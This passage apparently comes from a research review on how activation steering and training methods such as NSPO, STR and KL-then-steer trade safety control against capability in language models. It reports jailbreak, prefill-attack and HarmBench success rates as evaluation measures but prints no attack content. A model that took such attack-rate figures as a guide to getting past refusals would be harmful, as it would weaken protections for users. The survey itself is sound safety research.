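Adding DSAS to CAA gave more control for about the same loss in capability. MMLU fell by about one point with or without DSAS, and the two scores differed by less than 0.2 points in every model. On Gemma, CAST left MMLU unchanged but reduced toxicity very little, as would happen if its gate rarely fired.

The comparison may be unfair to AlphaSteer. Its matrix has millions of entries, and Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues point out that it can overfit when data are scarce. DSAS learns only one weight for each number in the activation, plus a constant, but it works only if a flat boundary can separate the two kinds of input. Otherwise, g stays near 0.5 everywhere and DSAS behaves like ordinary steering at about half strength.

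### Feedback between layers

Steering at one layer changes what later layers receive, so a fixed push at every layer can do too little or too much. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, treat this as a control problem, like keeping a room at a set temperature. At layer k, the error r(k) is the average activation on wanted examples minus the average on unwanted ones, measured after steering the earlier layers. Their method, PID Steering, uses the push

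u(k) = K_p r(k) + K_i [r(0) + … + r(k − 1)] + K_d [r(k) − r(k − 1)]

The first term corrects the current error, the second adds up past errors to remove the offset that the first would leave, and the third reduces overshooting. For instance, if the error is 4 at the first steered layer and 3 at the next, and the constants are 1, 0.1 and 0.05, the second push is 3 + 0.4 − 0.05 = 3.35.

On Gemma 2 2B, PID Steering reduced toxic outputs from 4.2% to 0.5%, while CAA reduced them to 1.2%. MMLU fell from 53.1% to 51.3% with PID Steering and to 51.7% with CAA. On Llama 3 8B, PID Steering reduced toxic outputs from 5.8% to 0.7%, while CAA reduced them to 1.8%. MMLU fell from 65.3% to 64.5% with PID Steering and to 64.3% with CAA. Steering with feedback therefore reduced toxicity more than CAA did at a similar loss on MMLU, but perplexity on Wikipedia was higher in both models.

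However, the feedback comes from averages over the training examples. The method then adds the same vectors to every input, including ordinary prompts that don't need steering. DSAS responds more directly to the current input. If earlier layers have already pushed an activation away from the toxic examples, DSAS's gate at the next layer reduces the steering strength.

### Steering only the first few tokens

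Another way to limit steering is to stop early. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, steered only the last token of the prompt, or five tokens starting there. In one example, steering the last prompt token made the model begin with "Sorry", and it continued with a refusal without further steering. The steered activation can still affect later tokens through attention, and the opening words become part of the text that the model continues.

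Stopping early leaves fewer tokens at which the push can cause a fatal error, but a shorter push may need to be stronger. Zhu and Zhu compare adding αr at several positions with adding βr at just one position j. If the attention weights aᵢ don't change, the two contribute equally to an attention head's output when

β = α(Σ aᵢ)/aⱼ

where the sum covers all the positions in the longer push. For five positions with equal weights, the single push must be five times as strong. In a real model the push also changes the attention weights, so the match is only approximate.

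The researchers tested four models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters on refusal, sentiment, politeness and two rules for formatting the final answer to a mathematics problem. Steering only a short prefix often kept much of the control that steering every token gave, while preserving more accuracy on mathematics or on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. On OLMo 3 7B, steering beyond a short prefix made the model only modestly safer and lowered its MMLU-Pro accuracy further. Steering every token more strongly also added little safety and substantially reduced capability.

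In the formatting tests, steering the model briefly at the start still influenced how it presented its answer after a long stretch of reasoning. Steering beat prompting when the answer had to appear in plain text. Prompting did well when the answer had to appear in a box, and also on sentiment and politeness.

In some settings, steering every token still controlled behaviour more strongly than steering only a short prefix. Zhu and Zhu also leave open how long the prefix's effect lasts in longer texts, and what happens when a task needs control at several stages. A model steered to sound cheerful at the start could drift back to its usual tone after several pages.

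### Behaviours wanted on every input

Refusal suits conditional steering because most inputs don't call for it, and when one does, the model only needs to write a short refusal, so damage to its reasoning hardly matters. A rule against discussing doses of medicine is similar. If the gate that decides when to steer were perfect, the model would not be steered when asked for 17 × 6, and only the intrinsic loss on questions about doses would remain.

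If every answer should be cheerful, the gate has to fire on all inputs, so q is 100% and the average loss is the full L. AlphaSteer can't help either. If the inputs to steer are the same as the inputs to protect, their activations have no component in the null space, so X is zero, the formula gives W = 0, and the model isn't steered.

A method that sets the strength per token, such as DSAS, could still steer selectively within an answer, making the adjectives cheerful and leaving the digits of a calculation alone. This requires the two kinds of token to have distinguishable activations at the steered layer, and any token that carries both tone and reasoning will still be steered. Prefix steering doesn't need to separate tokens this way, and its results on sentiment and politeness are the most direct evidence here that limiting steering can help with traits wanted everywhere.

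When a behaviour is wanted only on some inputs, a gate can restrict steering to those inputs, but it doesn't make steering less harmful there. For example, a gate might perfectly recognise the legal questions that a model should answer more cautiously. If these make up 5% of inputs and the steering vector lowers accuracy on them by 20 points, overall accuracy falls by only one point, but answers to legal questions are still 20 points less accurate.

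## Can training remove the cost of control?

Conditional steering leaves the model unchanged and steers it only under certain conditions. Developers can instead train the model to work normally while someone steers it, or train the wanted behaviour into its weights so that it needs no steering.

### Training a model to tolerate steering

A model never meets a steering vector during ordinary training, so nothing teaches its later layers to cope with one. Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Without Side Effects*, gave Llama 2 7B Chat that practice with a method called KL-then-steer. Each training step works as follows:

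1. Pick an unpleasant concept, such as crime or anger, and compute a vector from a few pairs of sentences, one about the concept and one about something harmless such as tennis.
2. Multiply the vector by a random strength, positive or negative, and add it to the model's activations.
3. Give the steered model ordinary questions and adjust its weights to reduce the KL divergence between its outputs and those of the original, unsteered model.

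One step in eight leaves out the vector, so that the model also stays normal without steering.

If this training worked on every input, steering would no longer do anything. Steering still affects jailbreaks because they look different from the questions used in training. The model learns to ignore the vector only on ordinary requests, so the training in effect creates an unplanned gate.

Stickland and colleagues then steered the model away from harmful answers. They measured its ordinary usefulness with MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversational questions, with GPT-4 marking the answers out of 10. They attacked the model with a set of jailbreak prompts and a "prefill" attack, in which the attacker writes the start of a harmful answer for the model to continue.

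| Model and steering strength | Successful jailbreaks | Successful prefill attacks | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 0 | 20.3% | 92% | 6.53 |
| Original, −0.5 | 19.3% | 86% | 6.05 |
| Original, −0.75 | 17.6% | 74% | 4.67 |
| Trained, 0 | 20.4% | 90% | 6.63 |
| Trained, −0.5 | 17.7% | 88% | 6.43 |
| Trained, −0.75 | 17.6% | 74% | 5.17 |

At a steering strength of −0.75, the two models resist both attacks equally well, so their capability losses can be compared fairly. Steering lowered the original model's score by 1.86 points, and training recovered 0.5 points of that loss. In a footnote, Stickland and colleagues liken losing one point to halving the compute used in pretraining. On that rough scale, strong steering still caused a large loss of capability after training. At −0.5, the trained model lost only 0.1 points, but it resisted prefill attacks hardly better than it did without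 steering.

Stickland and colleagues report 44% fewer successful jailbreaks with a 1.5% fall in MT-Bench score, but no single setting in their tables has both results. Among the combined methods, the setting with the lowest jailbreak success rate, 10.6%, scored 6.10 on MT-Bench, a fall of 6.6%.

The training did carry over to a behaviour it hadn't included. When a user suggested an answer to a TruthfulQA question, the unsteered original model chose that answer 71% of the time, and its accuracy was 28%. With an anti-sycophancy vector, the original model chose the suggested answer 41% of the time and the trained model 35%, and accuracy rose to 37% and 41% respectively. Steering improved accuracy in both models because many of the users' suggestions were wrong.

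KL-then-steer took 12 hours on one GPU. Fine-tuning the original model on safe answers took 50 minutes, lowered the jailbreak success rate to 14.3% and kept an MT-Bench score of 6.43. If developers know the behaviour they want in advance and it never changes, training it in directly looks like the better choice. KL-then-steer suits developers who need to change the behaviour, or its strength, from one request to the next.

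### Replacing the layer that receives the push

A more targeted method from September 2026 retrains only the part of the model where steering happens. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *STR*, replace one block of the network with a transcoder, which imitates the block's computation using a large set of features, few of them active at once. An SAE copies an activation, whereas a transcoder reproduces what a block does to it. The method is called Supervised Transcoder Replacement (STR), and its training minimises the sum of three losses:

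- with steering on, how improbable the wanted answers are;
- with steering on, how far the outputs on harmful requests move from the original model's;
- with steering off, how far the outputs on any of the training texts move from the original model's.

Yu and colleagues steer with a temporary vector during training. They then freeze the transcoder, discard that vector and compute new ones with existing methods, such as CAA.

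They steered three models for corrigibility and tested them on 1,073 harmful requests from three collections not used in training. These are the results for a vector trained only to produce the wanted answers. Corrigibility is the average probability of the corrigible answer, and attack success is the rate of harmful answers.

| Model | Measure | Unsteered | Steered | Steered with STR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
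| Gemma 3 4B | Corrigibility | 77.1% | 79.7% | 79.6% |
| | Attack success | 11.4% | 42.5% | 14.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Corrigibility | 73.2% | 82.0% | 84.1% |
| | Attack success | 10.9% | 35.0% | 12.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Corrigibility | 76.7% | 74.1% | 84.7% |
| | Attack success | 17.2% | 20.4% | 15.4% |

STR cut attack success on Gemma 3 4B from 42.46% to 14.42% with almost the same corrigibility. This removed about 90% of the harm that steering had added, so corrigibility can't have required that harm. But the gain in corrigibility on that model was small, at under three points. Some of the control also came from adding the transcoder, which made Gemma 3 12B five points more corrigible before any steering.

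Yu and colleagues didn't test the models on mathematics, knowledge or writing, so these results don't show whether the models kept their general capability. The training objective also gives little reason to assume they did, because it protects ordinary text only while steering is off. While steering is on, it protects only the responses to harmful requests.

Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, go further and pretrain a model to be steered. Their 3-billion-parameter model has a separate control input that lists features the next stretch of text should or shouldn't have. The model can read this input while writing, but the text can't alter it. Since the model learns from the start to use the control signal, steering doesn't have to put it in an unfamiliar state. Castillo and colleagues report stronger control than prompting or activation steering gives in comparable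 open models, with no loss of fluency. But fluent text can still contain wrong answers, and adding this input to an existing model would take a great deal of new training.

### A short history of the alignment tax

Training a behaviour into the weights can still reduce capability. As described earlier, Xu and colleagues found similar curves when they scaled up a finished LoRA and a steering vector. The term "alignment tax" for such losses dates to at least 2021.

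The early evidence was mixed. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) tested a prompt that describes a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Among models fine-tuned on code, smaller ones did significantly worse with the prompt, while those with 13 and 52 billion parameters did noticeably better. The prompt slightly lowered scores on Lambada, a test of predicting words in a passage, for models of every size.

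Developers then turned to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to write answers that people prefer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, called RLHF a "low-tax" technique. RLHF lowered scores on some public datasets, but mixing pretraining text into the training greatly reduced these losses. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reported "severe" taxes in small models, but larger models, with 13 and 52 billion parameters, improved on questions asked without worked examples and did as well as before on questions with them.

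Those gains may not recur. The models had mostly learned to continue text, so training them to answer requests probably helped them use what they already knew. Safety training now usually starts from a model that follows instructions well, which leaves less to gain.

*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) found that the more RLHF raised a model's reward, the worse the model did on older tasks. Simply averaging the model's weights from before and after RLHF gave the best trade-off between reward and performance on those tasks.

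In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) reviews the evidence on model size and finds that most comparisons cover only two to five sizes from one family. Canale proposes measuring how much capability each model loses in reaching the same safety target. Without a common target, a large model might lose less capability only because training changed its behaviour less.

In recent work, training a model to behave well often reduces its capability slightly. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding text about well-behaved AI systems to the pretraining data lowered average benchmark scores by 2 to 4 points. MMLU scores hardly changed, but some reasoning scores fell. In models trained to reason at length, part of the loss seems to come from the choice of training text. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) argues that safety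 examples written by people or other models give a worse trade-off between safety and capability than examples rewritten to resemble the model's own output. If rewriting the examples reduces the loss while the model learns the same safe behaviour, then the behaviour did not require that part of the loss.

### Training in the null space

*Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) introduces NSPO, a method meant to prevent the loss by restricting which weight changes training can make. NSPO uses the same kind of projection as AlphaSteer, but applies it to training updates instead of changes to the activations. The paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026.

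Suppose that a layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, and let the columns of K be its inputs on a sample of ordinary text. Training changes W by Δ. If ΔK = 0, then

(W + Δ)K = WK

and the layer's output on that text doesn't change. To enforce this, NSPO builds the projection UUᵀ from the directions that K doesn't use, as AlphaSteer does, and replaces each training gradient G with

GUUᵀ

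This projection deletes every part of the gradient that would respond to the sampled inputs. Niu and colleagues also prove that a small enough step along the new gradient can't make the safety objective worse. The step may not improve the objective either, since the projection can delete the whole gradient.

When the directions are completely unused, the protection on the sample is exact, however far the weights move. The first layer's outputs stay the same, so the second layer receives the same inputs, and so on through the model. In practice NSPO, like AlphaSteer, has to treat some slightly used directions (those with an eigenvalue below 0.0005) as unused, so the protection is approximate. The proof also assumes plain gradient descent. Optimisers such as Adam rescale each entry of the gradient separately, which can push an update back into the protected directions.

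Niu and colleagues computed the projection from 1,000 texts covering general instructions, mathematics and code. They then trained two models with reinforcement learning on about 11,000 safety prompts. The table compares their method with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one of two answers, here the safe one.

| Benchmark | Llama 3 8B | with DPO | with NSPO | Qwen2.5 7B | with NSPO |
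|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, HarmBench | 7.5% | 5.7% | 0.2% | 13.8% | 0.5% |
| Harmful answers, SORRY-Bench | 34.2% | 14.8% | 16.8% | 41.9% | 19.5% |
| MMLU | 63.8% | 57.8% | 63.6% | 71.7% | 71.7% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 23.2% | 21.1% | 22.5% | 27.7% | 27.7% |
| AlpacaEval (following instructions) | 96.2% | 93.6% | 93.2% | 94.4% | 94.3% |
| GSM8K | 75.4% | 62.6% | 76.4% | 81.7% | 82.0% |
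| MATH | 27.6% | 22.9% | 27.1% | 74.8% | 75.1% |
| OlympiadBench | 5.7% | 3.5% | 5.0% | 37.8% | 39.0% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 13.4% | 10.7% | 13.4% | 24.1% | 24.1% |

On Qwen, NSPO made the model much safer with no clear loss on any of the seven capability tests. Llama lost nearly 3 points on AlpacaEval and 0.7 on both SuperGPQA and OlympiadBench. DPO reached a level similar to NSPO's on SORRY-Bench but lowered Llama's GSM8K score by 13 points, so that level of safety didn't require that loss. NSPO had an advantage on GSM8K because the mathematics in its protected sample came from the same dataset, so the MATH and MMLU scores are stronger evidence.

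DPO and NSPO use different training algorithms, so Niu and colleagues also tried NSPO's algorithm without the projection. The model became safe but lost a lot of general capability. A KL penalty prevented most of that loss but made the model considerably less safe. Adding the projection gave better results for both safety and capability. Each training step then took about 5% longer on Llama and 8% longer on Qwen than with neither the projection nor the penalty.

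But the projection doesn't eliminate the trade-off. When Niu and colleagues increased the protected sample from 500 texts to 2,000, the models kept more capability but became less safe. A possible explanation, based on Young's geometric tax rate, is that each new protected direction leaves fewer directions available for the behaviour.

### Removing the gradients that harm other tasks

Orthogonal gradient projection protects far fewer directions. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, start with small sets of examples that represent abilities worth keeping. In the main experiments these were 200 examples of helpful answers and 200 of truthful ones. For each set they compute the gradient of the model's loss, which is the direction in weight space that would damage the ability fastest. They turn these gradients into perpendicular directions u₁ and u₂ of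 length 1, and remove both from the safety gradient g:

g′ = g − (g · u₁)u₁ − (g · u₂)u₂

Training then follows g′. The gradients change as the weights move, so Sun and colleagues recompute them every 30 steps during fine-tuning on example answers and every 5 steps during DPO.

The projected direction provably improves safety faster than any other direction that leaves the two reference losses unchanged to first order. This guarantee is local and doesn't extend to all capabilities. The table gives results for fine-tuning followed by DPO, with and without the projection.

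| Benchmark | Qwen2.5 7B | trained | with projection | Llama 3.1 8B | trained | with projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT (safety under jailbreaks) | 44.8 | 95.5 | 97.1 | 56.6 | 99.9 | 94.5 |
| WildChat (toxic requests refused) | 16.0 | 65.8 | 63.6 | 15.8 | 59.4 | 45.8 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 3.3 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 34.2 | 31.0 | 31.3 | 22.9 | 26.9 | 28.0 |
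| MMLU | 73.5 | 72.1 | 70.6 | 71.1 | 69.0 | 70.0 |
| IFEval | 64.3 | 51.9 | 64.0 | 67.3 | 43.3 | 57.7 |
| AdvGLUE (reworded language tasks) | 77.6 | 66.9 | 72.4 | 46.3 | 34.5 | 43.7 |

The projection succeeded most clearly on IFEval with Qwen, where it recovered nearly all of a 12-point loss at about the same level of safety. But Qwen still lost 5 points on AdvGLUE and 3 each on GPQA and MMLU, and its MMLU score was lower than after ordinary training. Llama still lost almost 10 points on IFEval. It also refused fewer toxic requests than the model trained without the projection, so some of its recovered capability may reflect weaker safety training.

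The summary score makes the method look better than this. Sun and colleagues average the percentage change from the original model across ten benchmarks, and the projection raises Qwen's average change from 34.0% to 42.7%. About 86% of that improvement comes from SimpleQA, where the model went from 0.5% correct to 3.0%. On Llama, SimpleQA accounts for more than the whole improvement. Sun and colleagues do advise readers to look at the individual scores.

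### What a first-order guarantee leaves out

A model with two weights, x and y, both starting at zero, shows the limits of such a guarantee. Suppose that the loss on a protected task is

x + ½y²

so its gradient at the start is (1, 0). Let the safety gradient be (−3, 4). An ordinary training step of size 0.1 moves the weights to (0.3, −0.4), which raises the protected loss by 0.38. With the projection, the gradient becomes (0, 4) and the weights move to (0, −0.4). The loss still rises by 0.08, because the first-order calculation ignores the curved term ½y².

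Smaller steps help only if the training procedure keeps recomputing the protected direction. Ten steps of size 0.01 along the original projected gradient end at the same point as one step of size 0.1 and cause the same loss of 0.08. Recomputing the direction after every step keeps the loss below 0.01. In Sun and colleagues' DPO test on Qwen, the SimpleQA score was 3.35% when they updated the directions every five steps and 1.50% when they never updated them.

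A more serious problem is that the projected step can harm a task nobody listed. If the loss on writing poetry is −y, the projected step raises it by 0.4, as much as the ordinary step does, because the projection removed only the x direction and poetry depends on y. A real model has billions of weights, so protecting two directions leaves almost every direction unprotected. Some unlisted tasks will be safe because they share directions with the listed ones, but the theorem doesn't identify which tasks these are.

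In Sun and colleagues' own tests, for example, protecting only helpful answers left the SimpleQA score at 1.94%, well below the original 3.33%. Protecting only truthful answers restored it to 3.17%, but gave lower scores on IFEval and a test of helpfulness than protecting both did.

The projection can also discard improvements, because it removes the helpful part of a step as well as any harmful part. If the safety gradient were (3, 4), the ordinary step would lower the protected loss by 0.22, but the projected step would raise it by 0.08.

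### Steering during training

A third method adds a steering vector during training and removes it afterwards. It uses persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits such as sycophancy or a tendency to hallucinate. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that software can derive a persona vector from a written description of the trait, using the same subtraction of averages as CAA.

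Preventative steering adds the vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning. Suppose a model has a hallucination level of 1 and the new training data pull it towards 5. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until the level is 5. If the vector supplies the extra 4 instead, the weights don't need to change in that direction, and the level returns to 1 when the vector is removed.

Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, tested this by teaching Qwen2.5 7B 1,000 facts about events after its training data ended. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on these facts from about 6% to 93%, but it also made the model hallucinate more on other questions. Steering against hallucination after training returned hallucination to its original level but cut accuracy on the new facts to 37%. Preventative steering reduced hallucination by the same amount and kept accuracy at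 79%. It also preserved the MMLU score, which steering after training substantially lowered. The remaining loss of 14 points is probably collateral, since a model can state a true new fact without inventing others.

In November 2026, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, checked whether a stable MMLU score meant that nothing else had changed. They fine-tuned three models on data that encourage sycophancy or hallucination, with preventative steering at strengths from 0 to 3. MMLU varied by at most 2.1 points as the strength changed, and coherence stayed level or rose slightly. Attack success on HarmBench was much less stable:

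| Model | Hallucination data, strength 0 → 3 | Sycophancy data, strength 0 → 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.0% → 22.0% | 8.2% → 11.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.3% → 4.4% | 20% → 14% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 91.2% → 6.3% | 48% → 48% |

With the hallucination data, steering made the models far safer, although their hallucination scores stayed at 70% or above. Much of the safety gain may have come from offsetting harm done by the training data. Without steering, attacks succeeded far more often after training on the hallucination data than after training on the sycophancy data, so the hallucination data had probably weakened refusal and the vector prevented some of that damage.

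The sycophancy results are less reassuring. Llama became slightly easier to attack on HarmBench but complied with fewer unsafe requests from XSTest. Qwen2.5 14B's HarmBench score ended where it started, but its compliance with unsafe XSTest requests rose from 42% to 59%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the small differences may be noise. Tang and colleagues may have found the traits themselves harder to suppress because they steered only one layer, whereas Chen and Arditi steered all of them. But the changes of 39 to 85 points with the hallucination data are too large to dismiss, and none of them showed up in MMLU scores.

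### Has the loss gone, or only moved?

Training has removed some of the loss. NSPO made Llama about as safe as DPO did, without DPO's damage to its mathematics, and STR removed most of the harmful answers that steering had caused. Both results rest on tasks that the researchers measured. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, concludes that the evidence supports measuring safety and usefulness together but doesn't justify assuming that a loss is unavoidable.

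It is harder to tell whether the rest of the loss has disappeared or moved to untested tasks. Neither NSPO nor orthogonal gradient projection was tested on harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, where a model trained to refuse is most likely to get worse. But protecting some tasks doesn't generally seem to shift the damage to others. Sun and colleagues' main reference sets contained no mathematics, yet the projection outperformed ordinary training in five of six comparisons on mathematics benchmarks, mostly by small margins.

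The extra computation is usually manageable. Orthogonal gradient projection took 2 hours 56 minutes, compared with 1 hour 49 minutes for ordinary fine-tuning and just over 4 hours for mixing in general data. Developers do this training once, while a loss of capability affects every later use of the model. They also need examples of whatever they want to protect, and choosing these may be harder than providing the extra computation.

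Most of these experiments used models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, so it is uncertain how much capability larger models would lose. Canale found that the compute needed to correct risky stated attitudes in Qwen2.5 models grew roughly as the 0.48 power of model size. By that rule, a model 144 times larger needs about 11 times as much compute. However, the growth was steeper among the largest models, and Canale did not measure how much capability the models lost.
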